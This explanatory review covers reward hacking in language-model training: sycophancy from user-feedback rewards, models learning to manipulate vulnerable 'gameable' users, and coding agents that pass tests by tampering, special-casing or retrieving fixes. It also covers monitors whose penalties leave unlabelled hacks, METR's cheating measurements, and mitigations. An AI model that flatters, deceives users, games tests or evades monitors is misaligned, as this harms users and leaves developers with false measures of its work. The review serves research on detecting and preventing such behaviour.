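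OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have improved the test results. The expert testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on user approval or on a fixed list of known problems.

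*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that several candidates reached the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of one that staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

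In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction as one of its remedies. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but the sycophantic model did better on it too. People may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them, so a reward for returning could have the same flaw as a reward for approval.

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI could directly observe the changes it had made, its test results and the released model's behaviour, but its explanation of why the changes produced sycophancy is much less certain. In its May account, the company calls this explanation an "early assessment" and says user feedback likely contributed. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

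To establish the cause, OpenAI could have retrained the model with one change left out each time and compared the results. Neither account reports such an experiment, the weights of the rewards, or the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff inside the company were more certain of the cause and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the changes made in April cannot be the whole explanation, because the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic.

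Later research gives some support to OpenAI's account of memory, but the evidence on user feedback is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also concerned true claims, where agreeing is appropriate.

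The exceptions matter for a chatbot that people ask for personal advice. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, the preference for the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In a collection from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points. Whether people prefer agreement evidently depends on who is judging and what they have been asked to do. Neither dataset consists of thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT, so the figures do not measure the signal that OpenAI used.

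A weak preference can grow under optimisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one group of small models with automated judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and another group with judges that rewarded the opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points. The team had picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that such growth can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

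To test the effect of memory, the same team placed a short description of the user before each question and tested 14 finished models. A description that matched the user in the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A description of somebody else changed the rate little. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the description from the question. The users were invented, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown, but the result is broader evidence than the scattered cases OpenAI had seen in 2025.

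Without waiting for a full explanation of the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. These measures add independent checks of real-world performance and still allow OpenAI to keep using thumbs-up data as a reward.

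GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, and OpenAI claimed in its system card to have made significant progress in minimising sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that a further update in October had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that some users thought the new model cold. Also in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so the company still had a commercial reason to prefer whatever users liked.

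### Models that targeted a vulnerable minority

An A/B test reports averages over many users, so it may show only an improvement when a model treats most people well and a few very badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user feedback could produce such a model.

The team used a language model to simulate users and rate each response from 1 to 10. Starting from a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they trained the policy over several rounds, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They used no reward model, so the policy could exploit only the simulated users themselves, not errors in a prediction of their feedback.

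| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a harmful urge and wants approval | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

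Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings. It also emerged in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the team then made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

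The model could learn to identify gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variant, half the users were gameable and the only sign of which ones was their favourite colour. The model learned to treat those who liked red as gameable. In another variant, all users sent the same opening message, so the model had to use their later replies to tell the two kinds apart. It made more mistakes, but behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

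The model trained with 2% gameable users would look better on average feedback. If those users' ratings rise from 3 to 9 and everyone else's stay the same, the overall average rises by 0.12. A reviewer who reads 500 random conversations would find about ten with gameable users, and a standard test whose questions contain none of the cues would not reveal the problem. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, this model scored no worse than the original.

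Annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting than users, because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user who gives feedback on their own conversation has already told the model a good deal about themselves, and memory of earlier conversations may add more.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the benchmarks, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched to a different exploit. Instead of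 lying about failed bookings, it steered users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

Because the users were simulated, it is uncertain how well the results predict what would happen with real users. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting reliably led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic, but argue that the risk exists even if only a small share of real users reward harmful answers. Whether a real chatbot would learn to target those users also depends on how much feedback they give and how strongly it counts in training.

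Neither OpenAI's accounts nor Meta's results show targeting of this kind, but their live tests were not designed to find it. Meta broke down its results by type of conversation, which might reveal a problem in companionship chats but not one confined to a few people within them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That would be about 560,000 people, but only about 70 in a test with 100,000 users. Even if a new model responded badly to all 70, their reactions would barely affect the average.

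## Coding environments with exploitable tests

A computer can score a programming task by running the finished code and checking its output. Such tests are easy to run and don't depend on anyone's mood, so they seem to give a more reliable training score than a user's reaction. But they check only what the programmers who wrote them thought to check, and an agent that can edit files and run commands may find ways to pass them without writing correct code.

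### How a model learns from tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Many of its training tasks come from repositories, which store a project's code and its history. To change an open-source project, someone submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that the project's maintainers accept or reject.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an automatic pipeline that turns pull requests into training tasks. The pipeline takes a pull request that fixed a reported problem and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. It then restores the repository to its broken state and gives the agent a description of the problem. When the agent has finished, the pipeline runs the tests and uses the result, pass or fail, as the training score. It only uses tests that fail on the broken code and pass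 on the human repair.

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model attempts each task several times. The algorithm then compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive A more probable and those in attempts with a negative A less probable. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an A of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. An attempt that passed by cheating gets the same A as one that solved the problem, so if cheating is easier, training will mostly strengthen the cheating. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

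### Common exploits

One familiar exploit is special-casing, in which the agent writes code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. Another is to alter the tests or the program that runs them. An agent may also look for the original human fix, which is often online because the projects are public.

The Qwen Team removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed attempts by one of its models, looking for behaviours that can lead to exploits.

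| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |

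Some of this behaviour is ordinary programming, since human programmers also read a project's history. Attempts that altered the tests or the program around them passed less often than average, perhaps because the agent resorted to tampering when it was already failing. Retrieving a finished solution was the behaviour most clearly associated with passing. But all the correlations were weak, and they can't show what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently on the same task.

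*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading model it tested tried to hack its reward, even in an environment that the researchers had hardened against reward hacking. The attempts recurred across problems, though models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. The paper argues that models learn to do this in training environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, but the behaviour of trained models alone can't show where they learned it.

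### How cheating distorts measurement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR (June 2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted a model as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task had ruled out.

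| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

How evaluators score cheating can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluators exclude those four attempts. Its time horizon would therefore be below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

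METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

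### Work that a maintainer would accept

For a coding agent, real-world performance can mean producing work that a project's maintainers would accept. A patch (a set of edits) can fail this standard without any cheating, because the tests cover only part of what maintainers care about.

METR (August 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which it found the human solution online. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests in detail and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed all the tests. Those four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had problems with documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that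 passed. The original work had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

Four passing pull requests is a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR (March 2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 repository problems.

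The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had accepted all of them before. To correct for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. If maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%.

The corrected acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points below without the correction. Even after the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem.

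Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this trend is much less certain than the gap itself. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant. The newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the figures may not hold for models from 2026.

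METR stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The result therefore concerns how well the tests measure finished work, and better instructions might close much of the gap. But a model in training gets its reward as soon as the tests pass, so the reward does not teach it to meet the maintainers' other requirements.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI pointed out in 2026 that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change, not as a general standard. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem whose tests had rejected a valid solution.

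### Adding a learned score to the tests

A learned estimate could supply some of what the tests leave out. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that reads the complete record of an attempt, called a trajectory, together with the resulting patch. It answers yes or no to the question of whether the agent solved the problem, and the probability of "yes" relative to "no" becomes a score s between 0 and 1. The combined objective is

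- 1 + s if the tests pass
- s if the agent finishes but the tests fail
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

The learned score s also gives the model more information than plain test results. If all eight attempts at a task fail, s still differs between them, so the model can learn from the better attempts.

The model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. That difference of 15 tasks would not be statistically significant if the two sets of results were independent, but the model trained with the combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks.

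| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The formula gives only weak protection against exploits, because a passing attempt earns at least 1 and a failing one at most 1. Suppose the learned score s is 0.9 for an honest pass, 0.3 for an exploit that passes, and 0.8 and 0.1 for two honest failures. The rewards are then 1.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.1. The exploit's 1.3 is above the average of about 1.03, so training still reinforces it. Even if the reward model scored the exploit at zero, its reward of 1 would be slightly above the new average of 0.95. The learned score would discourage the exploit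 if most of the other attempts passed honestly, because that would raise the average.

The reward model is also limited by its training data, which consist of about 100,000 trajectories from roughly 170 repositories. The labels came only from tests, so a trajectory that passed by exploiting a test counted as a success. The team removed tasks that no attempt had solved and expects a large and varied data set to average out the remaining errors, but averaging works better for random errors than for systematic ones. Because the reward model predicts test results, it can reflect real-world performance better than the tests do only where their errors average out. The benchmarks also use tests, so the reported gains don't show whether maintainers would accept more of the work.

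The experiments are more informative about how much data a reward model needs. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make best-of-n selection worse as n increased, which is another case of overoptimisation. The poorly calibrated reward model in the table was trained on 5,000 examples, which were fewer and less varied than the main model's training examples.

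Shum and colleagues also compared two early reward models, each trained on 20,000 examples. When used to select among finished attempts, the two models improved results by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards, one led to steady progress and the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all attempts. The model that made training collapse separated successes from failures less well and had about three times the calibration error. The usual evaluation of a reward model did not reveal this difference, which is an example of the objective mismatch that Lambert and Calandra described.

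### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against learned rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic. One rule rewarded correct answers, and another, with equal weight, rewarded the required format. The company avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning".

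This fits the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A rule that compares a number with the known answer needs no training data, so it has no gaps in coverage. The argument for such a rule is weaker for repository tasks, where the agent can act on its surroundings and the tests are an incomplete measure. Avoiding a learned reward removes one source of exploits but leaves those in the tests.

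*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the last stage of training for the full DeepSeek-R1 added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, while rules continued to score the reasoning tasks. According to the survey, learned rewards became feasible once the earlier stages had firmly established the model's reasoning.

### Checking tasks and monitoring behaviour

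In later work, the Qwen Team keeps the tests as the main reward and uses language models to check both the tests and the agent. Before training, an automated judge explores each task and decides whether the description contains enough information and whether the tests match the description. Some descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake.

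The team compared the judge with human annotators using F1, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were correct with the share of actual positives it found. Given the human repair, the judge scored 91% on clarity and 81% on whether the tests matched. Training on the tasks that passed this check improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a low pass rate can reflect a faulty test more than a difficult problem.

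The second safeguard monitors the agent's commands and edits for signs of hacking. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, with both safeguards, the share of hacked passes across three benchmarks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at that total would have thought the model had got worse.

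Any hack the reviewers missed would count as a clean pass, so the accuracy of the result depends on how many hacks they caught. The Qwen Team expects any fixed check to lose its value as models improve, and recommends rebuilding the checks along with the model.

### Penalties that cover only part of a hack

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when a monitor detects hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, considered two learned signals for this purpose: a classifier that recognises hacking, and a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. The researchers had given their models knowledge of the exploits beforehand, so the experiments do not show how readily an ordinary model would discover them. Once the models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also became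 more likely to deceive people and sabotage research. Preventing the cheating was one of the remedies that prevented this wider misbehaviour.

A penalty can prevent only the cheating that its labels cover. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which they deliberately left some forms of a hack unlabelled. In one, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model returned both its solution and the function that tested the solution, so it could cheat by altering the test. The monitor labelled only one of the three known ways to cheat.

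Without a penalty, the model learned the labelled hack and used it in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that hack but used an unlabelled one, which the monitor did not detect, in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues propose using the labels to decide which part of the model learns from an attempt, leaving the reward unchanged. Their method works as follows:

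1. They add two groups of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard.
2. When the monitor flags an attempt, only the second group learns from it.
3. When the monitor does not flag an attempt, both groups learn from it.
4. At every training step, the model also trains with only the first group switched on, in a separate environment without known exploits.
5. After training, they delete the second group.

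A flag does not reduce the model's reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding one. During training, it used the labelled hack in up to 38% of attempts. After the team deleted the added parameters, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, even though the labels covered only one form. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the team added and deleted the same parameters without using the labels, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the labels were necessary.

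The unlabelled hacks probably did not develop because the labelled one already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding another. In six smaller environments, penalties and the removal of flagged attempts again left high rates of unlabelled hacking. Gradient routing reduced it the most, but in these environments the team also applied some penalties to the part of the model it kept.

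The team also tried a version for imitation learning, training a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding attempts. Half of these contained hacks, but only a fifth of the hacks had labels. When explicitly instructed to cheat, the trained model did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that instruction, most methods led to little hacking, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

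Gradient routing often somewhat reduced performance on the intended task, because deleting parameters can also delete useful skills. It may also fail if what the deleted parameters learn from labelled hacks doesn't generalise to unlabelled ones. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so their results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found more generally that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was during training.

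### Predicting when hacking begins

If some exploits will remain in a training environment, it helps to know how long a model can train before it routinely uses them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the environment. Its method predicts this step from a few training runs that use less compute.

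It represents each task by three probabilities, for a correct attempt, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts B from the current probabilities S and updates them by a rule of the form

next S ∝ α(B) · S + β(B)

where α strengthens or weakens behaviours that the model already shows and β adds new ones. The method learns α and β from the cheaper runs. Both depend on the whole batch, so a hack on one task can make hacking more likely on others. (The full version applies the update on a logarithmic scale.)

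The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the predicted and actual rankings of the plans had a correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each plan as the prediction was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of the same plan vary so much that five give only a rough median. With only eight plans, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.85 is wide, from 0.37 to 0.97.

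These results come from a collection of 325 runs that took about 9,000 GPU hours. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach the onset of hacking sooner. The onset came earlier when models had more attempts per task, and when tasks were arranged from easy to hard. The number of attempts may matter because training can reinforce a hack only after it has occurred. If a model has a 2% chance of hacking on each attempt, the chance of at least one hack is 28% with 16 attempts and 73% with 64.

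Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for better ways to order and select the same tasks. Real training runs using the plans it chose lasted 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The learned estimate predicts the course of training, and the model never receives it as a reward, so the model can't learn to exploit it directly. The method delays hacking but doesn't remove the flaw that causes it. It works only for hacks that the researchers can detect, and they tested it on just two known loopholes with tasks from one pool.

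### Training on live user responses at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its Composer model partly on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated environment can reproduce a computer well, but the person directing the agent is harder to reproduce. Cursor therefore gives users the current version of Composer, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and runs standard tests. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

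Each update uses responses to the current version of the model or one very close to it, so the data closely reflect the model's current behaviour. The quadruped's real trials served the same purpose during its search, but there were only about 11 of them, while Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in each cycle.

In a live comparison, the method increased the rate at which the agent's edits remained in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement in satisfaction. Cursor gives no error margins. Keeping an edit is closer to a maintainer's decision than giving a heart reaction, the signal Meta used, but users may keep code whose faults they haven't noticed.

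Composer learned at least two exploits during this training. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a valid request, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write. If a difficult edit earns +1 with a probability of 30% and −1 otherwise, its expected reward is −0.4, so the model does better by asking a question, which earns 0, even when the request is clear. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

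Both exploits took advantage of the rules that turned users' responses into a reward, in particular the absence of a penalty when Composer produced nothing to judge. Neither required Composer to deceive users about its code. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such problems easier to catch, because real users complain when the agent does not do its job, whereas a simulator records a higher score. This works best when users can see the failure soon afterwards. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to increasingly work alone for several hours at a time, with users responding less often but judging a complete piece of work.

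## What a limited data set can and cannot support

Some simple arithmetic explains why a learned estimate can stop one exploit and miss another. Suppose training can produce three policies, with these invented values:

| Policy | Training score S | Real-world performance R | Learned estimate E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Known exploit | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New exploit | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

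The data behind E include trials of the known exploit, so E rates it correctly, but they include nothing like the new exploit, which E overrates by 0.6.

Under the combined objective S + λE, the honest policy scores 1.0 + 0.9λ, the known exploit scores 1.5 + 0.2λ, and the new exploit scores 1.8 + 0.7λ. The honest policy beats the known exploit once λ exceeds about 0.71, but it beats the new exploit only when λ exceeds 4. An engineer who has seen only the known exploit might set λ to 1 and think the problem is solved, until training produces the new one.

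A very large λ is also risky, because the search then does little except maximise E. If E scored the new exploit above 0.9, no value of λ would help, because the exploit would beat the honest policy on both S and E.

An uncertainty penalty can help even when the prediction itself is no better. Deducting 0.6 from the new exploit's estimate, because there are no data near it, leaves 0.1 and lowers the second threshold from 4 to 1. But this works only if the penalty falls mainly on the exploit. If the honest policy were just as unfamiliar and also lost 0.6, the threshold would still be 4.

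### When an accurate estimate guarantees a good policy

Suppose E is within ε of R for every available policy. Let π* be the policy with the best real-world performance and π̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

R(π̂) ≥ E(π̂) − ε ≥ E(π*) − ε ≥ R(π*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the accuracy of E, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest estimate. Maximising E therefore loses at most 2ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, policies worth 0.8 and 0.6 could both have an estimate of 0.7, and choosing the worse one would lose 0.2.

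The same steps give a weaker guarantee when π̂ maximises S + λE:

R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − 2ε − [S(π̂) − S(π*)] / λ

The extra term is the chosen policy's advantage in training score over the best policy, divided by λ. Even a perfect estimate can therefore fail if its weight is too low. If E equalled R in the table and λ were 0.5, the honest policy would score 1.5 and the new exploit 1.85.

The difficult condition is that E must be accurate for every policy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, examined which errors matter most. In the notation used here, their bound on the loss from maximising E simplifies to

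R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ [R(π*) − E(π̂)] + max over π of [E(π) − R(π)]

The first term is small if E rates at least one good policy fairly, even if it underrates many other good ones. The second is small only if E doesn't greatly overrate any policy, so overrating a single bad one can ruin the result.

An algorithm that takes its estimates at face value may therefore need data that are informative about every policy. Buckman and colleagues describe cases where such an algorithm does badly even with almost unlimited data from a nearly optimal policy, because those data provide little information about other policies. They expect most real tasks to be close to the worst case. Good policies are rare and there is little data on most policies, so a policy whose value E overestimates is likely to be bad.

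Pessimistic algorithms, such as MOPO, maximise E − u, where u is at least as large as the error in E. MOPO's guarantee implies that they need good data about only one good policy. An algorithm can also subtract only a fraction α of u. Raising α reduces the possible harm from overrated policies but increases the penalty on good ones, and the best value generally lies between 0 and 1.

Buckman and colleagues also show that penalising distance from the recorded behaviour is a special case of this approach, with a very crude measure of uncertainty. Such a penalty can rule out a policy that combines well-recorded situations in a new way. Training with it may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

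### Why a small average error is not enough

Researchers usually report a model's average error on held-out data. Suppose a predictor E is exact for 999 policies, none worth more than 0.9, and gives a worthless exploit a value of 1. The average error across all 1,000 policies is 0.001, but maximising E selects the exploit.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem for best-of-n selection. They measured the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error, ε², over the starting model's answers. Rare answers have little influence on this average, so their errors can be large even when the average is small. With ε = 0.01, the reward model could overrate 1% of answers by 0.1, or 0.01% of answers by 1, since both give a mean squared error of 0.0001.

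A batch of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one from a group that makes up 1% of the output, and a batch of 10,000 has the same chance for a group that makes up 0.01%. The possible loss therefore rises in proportion to ε√n, from about 0.1 to about 1 as the batch size n goes from 100 to 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, losses of this size can occur.

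They also measured coverage with a single number,

C = average of π*(y) / π₀(y) over answers y from π*

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π*(y) is the probability under a better policy. If the better policy always gives the ideal answer and the starting model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. For C of at least 16, every selection method has some case in which its loss is at least ¼ε√C. In this example, that is 0.025. Halving this minimum would take either half the error or a starting model that gives the ideal answer four times as often.

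Huang and colleagues propose picking an answer at random instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The probability of picking an answer rises only linearly with its score above a threshold, so an answer with a very high score cannot dominate. The method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the new method kept its gains. But the method's main setting needs tuning, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which an engineer may not know.

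Block later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block point out that most reward models learn from comparisons, which makes the size of a score somewhat artificial. They measure a reward model's error by how often it orders two typical answers wrongly, and success by how often the selected answer beats one from the starting model. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, and Huang and colleagues' method can do much worse than Sriraman and Block's new variant. They agree, however, that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking when n is too large.

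### The best of many noisy estimates

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate can make it look better than it is, even when no exploit exists. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. Each error has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 3.09 standard deviations, so the largest is usually close to that value. The largest error averages slightly more, about 3.2, because it is occasionally much larger. The average is 1.5 for ten policies, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000.

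*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. It is also called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when some of the differences between candidates are real. Leaving out a term for errors in measuring the current system, it is

average overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

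where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum from the previous paragraph. If half the variance is real, the best-looking of 1,000 candidates appears 3.2σ better than average and is really 1.6σ better. The estimate is inflated, but selection still helped.

Accepting only candidates that appear to be improvements has a similar effect, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change appears to be an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 1.53 points, so the apparent gain averages about 0.53 points.

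*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen policy from choosing the wrong one. If all 1,000 policies are equally good, the estimate for the chosen policy is too high, but no other choice would have been better. A policy can therefore perform worse than predicted without having learned an exploit. Performing worse than the starting policy is stronger evidence of an exploit, because random errors of equal size would normally leave the selected policy at least as good as average.

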